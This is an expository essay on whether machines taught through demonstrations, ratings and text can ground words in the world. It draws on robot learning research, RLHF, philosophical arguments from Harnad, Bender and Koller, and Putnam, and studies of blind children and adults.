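# The grounding problem for machines that learn from human demonstration and feedback

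## What a learner receives from a human teacher

People can teach a machine a task without programming each step. They can perform the task while sensors record them, describe what they want, or watch the machine's attempts and rate them. The grounding problem is whether a machine taught this way can work out which thing a word refers to, what a movement was for, and what the teacher approved of when giving a rating. The machine receives the recordings, words and ratings through a limited set of sensors and acts through a limited set of controls, which together form its interface, or channel. Much of what the teacher perceives and intends never passes through this channel.

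The owner of a two-armed kitchen robot says "clear the table" and steers its arms by remote control. One gripper picks up a bowl and passes it to the other, which sets it in the draining basket. The arms do the same with a second bowl. The owner leaves a third bowl on the table because a guest has gone to answer the door and will come back to finish the soup. Later the robot works alone and the owner rates each attempt.

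Leaving out the soup, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, ran an experiment much like this with a real two-armed robot and two bowls. The learning system received very little at each moment:

- color images from three cameras, one overlooking the scene and one on each wrist
- the text of the instruction
- twenty numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the two grippers

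It put out twenty numbers of the same kind, which told the grippers where to go next.

Many recordings of human demonstrations omit touch. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes a one-armed robot whose recordings keep two camera views, six joint positions and a gripper command. The researchers discard depth and motor effort before training. This matters little for some tasks, but according to *TacClip* (2026), a paper on a clip-on touch sensor, recordings of sight or motion alone can omit forces on which success depends. The teacher may also lose the sense of touch. People often record demonstrations with a hand-held gripper on a pistol grip, and *A Visuo-Tactile Data Collection System with Haptic Feedback for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that this handle keeps them from feeling the contact forces directly, so they struggle to demonstrate delicate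 actions.

A better sensor could supply the missing information about touch. The owner's knowledge, aim and reasons are harder to supply, because the robot's cameras can record that two bowls moved and one did not, but not that the guest is coming back.

### State, observation, action and reward

Robotics has standard terms for this situation. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define the state of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with all later inputs, determines how the system will develop. An observation is whatever the sensors deliver, which may be much less than the full state. Their example is a robot with a satellite positioning sensor, which measures the robot's position but not which way it faces. An action is a command to the controls. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, giving either one fixed action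 for each observation or a set of probabilities over several.

A reward function gives each situation a score, and the return is the sum of those scores over a sequence of events. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and one sensible policy turns the heater on below 70. If the room is within that range at seven of ten readings, the return is 7. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Many versions give later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones.

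Textbooks usually write a policy as a function of the state. A thermostat comes close to this, but a kitchen robot has only its observations. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treats the current observation as if it contained everything that bears on what happens next, and notes that this is "not true in general" but a common simplification. In the kitchen, the simplification fails at the third bowl, because two tables can produce identical camera images when a guest is coming back to only one of them. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the observations do not reveal the full state of the world.

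### Learning from demonstration

A demonstration is a record of a human doing a task, from which a machine learns to do it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the term only for records that include the demonstrator's actions, while other writers also apply it to plain video, from which the learner has to infer the actions.

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observations. An engineer collects pairs of observations and actions, then tunes a model's parameters until its predictions fit the record. A common penalty for poor predictions is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the human took. This calculation includes no term for a goal. If the policy gave the action a probability of 0.5,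 the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9, it falls to 0.11.

The method is old and can work very well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's name to Bain and Sammut in 1996, but cites as an early success ALVINN, a self-driving system that Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. ALVINN mapped a camera image of 30 by 32 points to one of 30 outputs through a single layer of five artificial neurons, and it drove across North America.

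The best-known weakness of learning from recorded demonstrations is that errors accumulate. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation the human never encountered while recording, where the policy has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger mistake. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to let the robot run, ask the human for the right action in the situations it reached, and train again on the enlarged record. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 remote-controlled demonstrations of table clearing, and a policy trained only on these succeeded in 20 percent of 30 trials. They attribute such failures to short phases where an error of a millimeter decides the outcome. A robot can pick out the right bowl and still fumble it, so the low success rate should not count as evidence that it misunderstood the task.

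Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to infer the reward that the human seems to pursue, then looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast with behavioral cloning as one between "why" the expert acts and "how". Gammelli and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. With behavioral cloning, the robot learns a habit such as turning right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, it might instead infer that the expert favors roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference it can apply anywhere in the city.

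In the simplest version, the engineer lists features of a situation (speed limit, stop signs) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The return of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the feature totals that the policy can expect to collect. If the expert acts optimally, the true weights must satisfy

w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(π) for every policy π,

where w stands for the weights and μ for the expected feature totals. The trouble is that many sets of weights pass this test. Setting every weight to zero passes it, since every policy then does equally well. In the kitchen, "one point for each empty bowl in the basket" and "one point for each white bowl in the basket" explain the demonstrations equally well if the empty bowls happened to be the white ones.

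Several methods choose among the candidates by an extra principle, such as preferring the explanation that assumes least beyond the data. Apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, avoids this choice. If the robot's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then the robot's return differs from the expert's by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. This is a strong result because it doesn't require knowing what the teacher wants. But it covers only rewards built from the listed features. If those features don't include whether a guest is coming back for a bowl of soup, matching the expert on all of them doesn't guarantee that the robot will handle the soup correctly.

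### Learning from feedback

Feedback is a human's evaluation or correction of what a machine did, such as a rating or a choice between two outputs. It helps most where people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily demonstrate it or write it as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) motivate their method with the example of a robot that has to clean a table. They observe that nobody knows quite how to write the reward function, which would have to be a function of the robot's sensors.

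One system learns a reward function from human comparisons. A person watches two video clips of a policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network updates its estimate of the reward to fit the answers so far, while the policy trains to maximize that estimate. About an hour of such judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot novel behaviors such as a backflip. In earlier systems, people scored single actions. Lambert names one of these, TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, as among the first methods closely related to the modern one.

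To get from choices to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the current estimate gives one attempt at clearing the table a return of 3 and another a return of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose the first attempt with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent. The prediction would be 50 percent if the returns were equal and 88 percent if they differed by 2. Training penalizes the estimate by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. With returns of 3 and 2, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first attempt and 1.31 if the person chooses the second, so the less expected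 choice changes the estimate more.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can never fix an absolute level of reward. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73 percent to about 71 percent and caps every prediction at 95 percent.

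Robot builders now combine demonstration and feedback. Amin and colleagues start with a policy trained on demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task, and label each attempt by its outcome. People may also take over during an attempt to correct a mistake. A second network learns from all these data to predict how far the robot is from success, and the researchers use its predictions to identify which actions improved the robot's chances. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that labels each as good or bad. This more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry. Jiang and colleagues had their robot practice the difficult parts of table clearing, with human interventions and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then transferred the resulting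 skill to the main policy, which succeeded in all 30 trials.

### Three questions about meaning

Even when the robot scores perfectly with two bowls and a basket, we still don't know what it learned from its teacher. Three questions remain, one for each kind of signal.

The robot receives the instruction as text and the table as colored points. Something has to connect the word "bowl" with bowls, rather than with round pale patches in the image or the objects that the arms usually move. This is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

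A learner has to work out what an action aims at and what information it responds to. The owner's arm may have swung wide to avoid a glass, or out of habit. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the questions every designer has to answer, because recordings contain redundant information and motions the robot should not copy. The untouched third bowl is a harder case, because the fact the owner responded to is not in the record.

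A low rating might be about the spilled soup, the slow pace, the final look of the table or the attempt as a whole. The logistic model leaves out this ambiguity. It assumes that the person compares the returns of exactly the two courses of events that the learner has recorded. Some theorists of reward learning make this assumption explicit as a "grounding function".

### Turing on teaching a machine without legs or eyes

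In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, which he thought would be easier than programming an adult's. He doubted that the machine could be taught exactly as a normal child is, because it would have no legs, so nobody could ask it "to go out and fill the coal scuttle", and it might have no eyes. He did not think this mattered much. He took the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education can succeed provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

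A robot that trains once on a fixed set of recordings does not meet the condition that communication go in both directions, because nothing travels back to the teacher. With rating and correction, information does travel back, since the teacher responds to what the machine did. Keller's case is limited evidence about machines in general, because she shared touch and a human body with her teacher.

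Turing also argued that if a teacher has only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. The same kind of limit applies to the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected. A person could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, and a choice among four answers carries at most two bits. One set of experiments used 700 comparisons, or at most 1,400 bits, about as much as a sentence or two of plain text. Simulated robots learned to move from this little information, which suggests that the answers mostly selected among possibilities already present in the machine's own experience.

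Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels so that the teacher could give orders in some language and avoid most of the rewards and punishments. He left open how the machine would learn the language. At the end of the paper, he wrote that one could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or give the machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought "both approaches should be tried".

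## What grounding means and whether words alone can supply it

Turing's plan of teaching English by pointing and naming assumes a pupil that can see what the teacher points at. Many machines now start from text. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast collection of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and engineers often build robot policies on top of one. The model has processed the word "bowl" many times before the robot's cameras first record a bowl. If text alone can connect the word with bowls, the robot's owner has much less to teach; otherwise, the connection has to come from cameras, demonstrations and ratings.

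Grounding is the connection between a signal and what the signal is about. The philosophical debate concerns connections that do not depend on an outside interpreter. If ants crawling across sand happen to trace the word "bowl", a passer-by can read it, but the ants have not mentioned a bowl. Philosophers call the meaning of such marks extrinsic, because the reader supplies it. When the robot's owner says "bowl", the word has intrinsic meaning, because the owner is talking about bowls whether or not anyone interprets the sound. A machine's internal states are grounded in this sense if they are about something regardless of what people read into them.

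### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) raised this question about symbol systems, the kind of program that had long dominated artificial intelligence. In a symbol system, explicit rules combine tokens purely by their shape, and an outsider can give the whole system a consistent interpretation. A program might contain the rule that anything marked BOWL and EMPTY goes into the thing marked BASKET. It would run the same way if the programmer replaced BOWL with Q17 throughout, because the link between BOWL and bowls exists only in the programmer's mind.

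Harnad compares the program's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings of characters. An adult who already speaks another language would find this difficult, though perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in much this way, but they could draw on a first language and on experience of the same world the writers lived in. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that this is closer to the situation of a pure symbol system.

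Harnad argues that anyone who expects to connect a program's symbols to the world by attaching a camera underestimates the work of picking out what each symbol refers to. He proposes building meaning up from the senses. The system first forms iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects project onto its sensors. From these it extracts categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from anything that might be confused with them. Elementary symbols are names for these categories, and the system can then learn other words by description. Once it has "horse" and "stripes", it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes without ever having seen one.

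A dictionary therefore becomes useful once some of its words are connected to the world by something other than definitions. Harnad's argument requires only that the chain of definitions end in such words, not that every word have its own sensory experience behind it.

### Five meanings of "grounding"

Unlike the programs Harnad had in mind, language models represent each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's question still applies, because a vector related only to other vectors seems no better grounded than a symbol that leads only to other symbols. They also found that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different connections.

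| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the movement of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
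| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of an exchange | A listener asks the speaker to rephrase a garbled sentence until both have the same dog in mind |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of knowledge | MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, compares a patient's symptoms with its stored rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another but don't explain how either is about the world. Even if two people agree perfectly on how to use "bowl", something still has to make the word refer to bowls. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they permit.

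The dismissal of sensorimotor grounding is the most debatable step, since Harnad's iconic representations do come from objects in the world. But a camera image of a bowl also depends on the lamp, the lens and the tablecloth, so its causal origin alone does not establish that the image, or a word attached to it, is about the bowl.

### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text is not enough. In its thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. The octopus can keep up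 small talk, and when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, a few words of praise are enough. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot give a useful answer because it does not know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (sounds, marks or bytes) and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.
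2. The octopus receives only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two kinds of thing from data about only one of them.
4. Therefore the octopus cannot learn meaning.

The bear scene gives the argument little support today, because language models now answer requests of this kind sensibly. They have learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons by people who have handled them. Their success counts against the prediction that such a system would reveal its lack of understanding. But Bender and Koller could accept this and still maintain that a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows what a bear is, so their premises need separate replies.

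Coelho Mollo and Millière question what "only form" means in premise 2. The octopus receives only telegraph signals, but what happens on the islands affects which signals arrive. If it rains, the islanders are more likely to mention rain. Language also copies some of the world's structure. People tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and to place words for closely related things near each other. So data about form are also, indirectly, data about the world. This is surely right, but it doesn't show that the octopus has learned what the words mean, because a signal can carry information about something without being about it in the way a word is, as smoke does with fire.

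Premise 3 has a mathematical version. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues imagined a learner that can consult statements of equality, like a line in a computer program asserting that 2 + 1 equals 3. The learner succeeds if it gives two expressions the same representation exactly when they always have the same value. They proved that this is possible in a language where every expression keeps its value in every context, but that no algorithm can do it in some languages where values change with context, as the value of "x" does in a program.

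Even the learner that succeeds has learned only which expressions are equivalent. It can represent "2 + 1" and "3" the same way while having no information about which number they name.

One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen showed how to calculate which sentences entail which from a model's probabilities, assuming that the probabilities are perfectly accurate and that people avoid telling listeners what those listeners can already infer. For example, few speakers will add "there is a bowl on the table" after "three bowls are on the table".

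A 2024 follow-up tested a similar calculation on real language models. The calculation detected entailment well above chance, but only when the researchers reversed its direction, evidently because real writers repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumed. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the study as evidence that models can learn entailment from patterns in text. Text therefore does reveal some semantic relations, though the theory of how it does so needed revision.

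Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 1. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of meaning is conceptual role, which is how an internal state relates to other internal states. A state counts as the concept of a bowl partly because it leads to thoughts of soup, hollowness and spilling. Philosophers who hold such views often point out that "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we can't tell whether a model has meanings just from the fact that it learned from text, and we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

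But to pick up a bowl, a robot needs both the right relations among its concepts and a concept of a bowl that guides its gripper to the bowl rather than the basket.

### Why relations among words leave referents open

A small example shows how much relations can settle. A robot looks at a table with a basket in the middle and an identical bowl on each side. It already knows which things "bowl" and "basket" refer to. It also knows that "left" and "right" name the two directions along the table, but not which word names which. Its teacher supplies true sentences:

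- A bowl is to the left of the basket.
- A bowl is to the right of the basket.
- Anything to the left of the basket has the basket to its right.

Swapping "left" and "right" in all three sentences leaves them all true, and more sentences of the same kind would not help. If we number the places on the table 1, 2 and 3 from the left, the bowls are at 1 and 3 and the basket is at 2. "Left of" then holds for the pairs (1,2), (2,3) and (1,3), and "right of" holds for the reversed pairs. Exchanging places 1 and 3, as a mirror would, still leaves bowls at 1 and 3 and the basket at 2, but the "left of" pairs become (3,2), (2,1) and (3,1), which are the "right of" pairs. Any sentence built from these four words and logical words such as "every" and "not" therefore keeps its truth value when "left" and "right" are swapped.

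Then the owner puts a third bowl at place 4. "Two bowls are to the right of the basket" is now true, and its swapped version is false, so a robot that can see the table and count can rule out all but one reading. Relations among words determine what the words refer to up to a symmetry of the scene, and a single asymmetric fact can remove that symmetry. Since few real scenes are exactly symmetric, a learner that can see the world and has plenty of text should face little ambiguity of this kind.

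Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that fits this expectation. Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples that matched direction words with positions in a grid of text characters. GPT-3 could then apply other direction words to new grids, even rotated ones. Training on text had plausibly supplied the relations among the directions, and the examples linked them to the grid.

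The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more radical argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which applies to a learner with no view of the table at all:

1. Suppose that the only constraint on what words refer to is that certain sentences must come out true.
2. Take any interpretation that makes them true, exchange the objects in any way whatever, and adjust the reference of every word to match.
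3. Every sentence keeps its truth value under the new interpretation.
4. Therefore the truth of the sentences does not determine what the words refer to.

Step 2 adjusts what the words mean to match the exchange π. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a word that applied to x now applies to π(x). If π exchanges the things at places 1 and 2, the first bowl and the basket, then "basket" now refers to the first bowl, and "bowl" applies to the basket and the other two bowls. "Left of" now means an odd relation that holds for (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) and so on, rather than a direction. "A bowl is to the left of the basket" is still true, because the thing at 2 now counts as a bowl, the thing at 1 counts as the basket, and the new relation holds for (2,1). "Two bowls are to the right of the basket" is also true. The third bowl therefore removed the ambiguity only for a robot that could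 compare the words with something other than words.

The usual reply denies premise 1. People's use of "bowl" has a causal history that involves bowls, and this limits what the word can refer to. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference only adds another sentence, in which someone could reinterpret the word "causes" too. His critics responded that the causal connection itself limits reference, whether or not anyone describes it. That response seems right. The question about language models is then whether the causal history that ties human words to things extends to the states of a model that learned from those words, rather than whether the internal structure of text picks out a unique interpretation.

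### What training could add

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) states two conditions for referential grounding. The information condition requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world through an appropriate causal route. The selection condition requires that a history of selection gave the state the function of carrying this information.

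The idea of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping by past hearts explains why there are hearts today. For the same kind of reason, the function of some neurons in the visual cortex is to detect edges. If such a neuron fires when no edge is present, that firing is an error because the neuron was selected to detect edges. A mere correlation between firing and edges would not be enough to make it an error.

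Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models satisfy the information condition fairly easily, through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the word from others, who learned it from others, back to people who handled the material. A language model is connected to uranium through the same kind of chain.

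The selection condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to be a task about words. Their main argument relies on later training with human feedback. Chatbot developers train the model on people's comparisons of its answers, much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, and people usually judge the answers partly on accuracy. If an internal state survives this training because it helped the model give accurate answers, then its success depended on how things are in the world, and it acquired a function that involves the world.

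The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that most of a model's abilities come from the earlier training on text, so it would be odd if such a marginal later stage of training determined whether its words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate matters, since even simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a system can produce impressive output without any such states.

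A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, so the ratings could select for a state that tracks what raters find convincing just as well as for one that tracks the truth. The argument needs evidence about particular models and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

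Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorizing descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers nevertheless found directions in its internal activity that encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When they altered this activity so that it encoded an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

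This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. It is weaker evidence about bowls, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the position, while no text determines what is on the owner's table. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case.

On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learned only from text can meet both conditions without one. SayCan, a system from 2022, illustrates why a body is not sufficient. A language model broke spoken requests into steps, and a separate controller moved the robot. The language model never trained on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements could not change what the model's states were about. Images are not sufficient either. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for grounding on this account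 because its training rewarded only correct matches.

The situation changes when training connects perception, action and success. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière name Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from Physical Intelligence as models in which some internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that work. The espresso-making robots of Amin and colleagues belong to the π series. On this account, an owner's demonstrations and ratings can help determine what a robot's internal states are about, as well as teach it to carry out tasks.

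Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, asked why an ordinary industrial controller would not qualify too, since engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept much of this, because they insist that a state can have content without the system having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. But this makes grounding in their sense a rather modest achievement.

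### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. On this account, people connected the word "snow" with snow by seeing and touching it, and by making claims about it that others could ask them to justify. A model can learn the patterns that resulted in their writing and produce "snow is white" at suitable moments without having any such connection itself. The paper makes the same reply to Piantadosi and Hill, arguing that the conceptual roles in human minds themselves depend on sensory experience and social practice, and that a model copies only the traces of those roles in text.

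Their formal analysis compares two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can put the question to a model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if

P(AI) ⊆ P(human),

which means that every proposition in the model's answer is also one that the texts would support. A hallucination is a proposition that breaks this rule, such as a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented and the airline's own documents did not contain. In the diagram of the two routes, people also have a direct arrow to the world, labeled experience. The model has no such arrow.

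The inclusion rule is a sensible measure of reliability, but it doesn't establish the thesis about grounding. Floridi and colleagues drew their diagram without an experience arrow on the model's route, so they can't count its absence as a result. The real disagreement is over whether an indirect connection is enough. Both sides agree that a model's link to uranium passes through human writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough, as it is for most people who talk about uranium. Floridi and colleagues disagree because those people, unlike the model, have direct experience of many other things.

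Floridi and colleagues extend their verdict to present-day robots, arguing that a robot processes digital representations from its sensors and lacks the experience that people have. This standard is very demanding. Human eyes also deliver signals rather than objects, so the difference must lie in experience or in the rich coupling of a living body with its surroundings. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a much more sophisticated robot could qualify.

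Other philosophers see inheritance as the normal way for words to refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to language models, which are trained on words with a history of use. Saul Kripke made the point about people decades earlier. The only thing many people have heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind found them first. People who repeat this false claim are still talking about Peano, because the history of the name, rather than their beliefs, determines whom it refers to. If the same history reaches a model's output through its training text, the model's "Peano" may refer to him too.

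Rhee accepts this, but thinks that a historical chain explains too little about how a model uses the reference it inherits. He criticizes "referential atomism", the habit of treating reference as a link between one word and one thing. Since we cannot inspect what another person has in mind when they say "Paris", we judge that they mean the French capital because they can describe it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, draw the right conclusions, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee calls such an organized set of abilities and dispositions a referential profile. People form their profiles through perception, memory and social life. A model might have a derivative profile, built during training from the traces of human practice in text and stored across many numerical parameters.

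This proposal gives researchers more to test than the metaphor of a word hooking onto an object. They can check whether a model keeps the two cities apart over a long conversation and whether its internal activity changes accordingly. But a profile made only of relations among words is still vulnerable to Putnam's objection that the objects could be exchanged. Rhee avoids this by tracing the profile back to people who dealt with the real Paris, so he still relies on the inheritance that Floridi and colleagues reject.

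### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

Knowing exactly how a model works would not settle some of these disagreements. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that has never been trained but whose parameters, by coincidence, match those of a trained language model, so that it gives the same answers. On their account its states would be about nothing, because they have no history of selection. A defender of conceptual role would say that the two models have the same meanings, since their internal relations are identical. No experiment on the two models could settle this, because the disagreement is only about what "meaning" requires. Experiments also can't settle whether an indirect connection through human writers counts as grounding, or whether meaning requires experience or being answerable to other people for what one says. The answers don't change what the robot will do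 with the bowl, but they may matter for other reasons, for instance when people ask who is responsible for a false statement.

Other questions have factual answers. Researchers can find out whether text contains enough information to separate left from right, whether an internal state changes with the board or the table, and whether altering that state changes what the machine does. They can also investigate whether training on ratings favored states that track the truth or states that track what raters like to hear.

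For someone teaching a robot, the most important question about grounding may be what exactly the robot's internal states track. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn in their post that a machine's internal content may be partly alien, because its training need not lead it to divide up the world as people do. A robot that has cleared a hundred white bowls might have a state that responds to round, pale things rather than to bowls. Its owner would not notice the error until someone put a black bowl and a white plate on the table.

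## How much can be learned when senses are missing

An owner can test how a robot identifies bowls by putting out a black one. Psychologists test people in a similar way. In the seventeenth century, John Locke supposed that a person blind from birth could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that yellow was a texture. Researchers have since asked blind people what they know about sight, colors and how animals look. Language models allow a more extreme test because some learned from text alone.

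### What a blind child means by "look"

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, compared a blind three-year-old girl with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When told to touch a table, the blind girl tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, she kept her head still and ran her hands all over its surfaces. When told to touch it but not look at it, she only banged it. The blindfolded children turned their covered eyes toward the table, even when told to look with their hands. Landau and Gleitman concluded that "look" meant the same to all of them, to explore with the sense one mainly relies on. One blind child is limited evidence for this conclusion, but *A blind child's meaning for look* describes the same behavior in a totally blind three-year-old boy.

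The girl also understood how looking works for people with sight. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned around to show the back of her pants. To stop her mother from seeing something, she put her body in the way.

Color words were harder for blind children to learn. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, Gleitman (1990) reports that the children knew that cows might be green and ideas could not, but did not know what property of a cow "green" described. One child, asked why the flowers in the woods were pink, answered, "Because we name them pink!"

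The girl's use of "look" can't be explained only by her mother saying it when something was within reach. In recordings from before the child used any verbs, Gleitman found that a relevant object was within reach in 72 percent of the mother's uses of "look" and 39 percent of her uses of "see", but in 97 percent of her uses of "give" and "put". Nearness alone would therefore have picked out the wrong verbs. Sentence structure supplied more information. The mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never used "give" or "put" before a whole clause like that. Landau and Gleitman showed that nearness and sentence structure together distinguish all the common verbs in the recordings, although this doesn't prove that the child used that information.

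### What blind adults know about sight and color

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar in meaning the verbs were in each of 2,041 pairs. The researchers compared each group's ratings with those of a larger sighted group, using a correlation that is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For verbs of seeing, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind adults and 0.84 for the 22 sighted adults. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "flash", it was 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones and steady light from flickering light.

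Bedny and colleagues thought it unlikely that the blind participants knew only which words tend to occur together in other people's speech, partly because blind people also define such words sensibly and use them appropriately in conversation. That is a fair argument about people, but the similarity ratings alone could not have settled the question, since language models can also produce good ones.

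Larger differences appear when the questions are about particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by color. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, while blind people made no such groups.

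This pattern counts against the idea that blind people learn how animals look mainly from descriptions. Color was the easiest of the three properties to describe. Sighted people labeled their color piles in a word or two and mostly agreed on the labels, while their labels for shape were long and varied. If descriptions were the main source, blind people should have known color best.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer appearance from the kind of animal. Birds have feathers and most land mammals have fur, but color follows no such rule. The blind participants' mistakes fit this account. Thirty percent thought elephants had fur, and half thought hippos did. Slightly more than half said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule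 out Locke's explanation that blind people know shapes from touch and so can connect a description of a shape to something they have felt.

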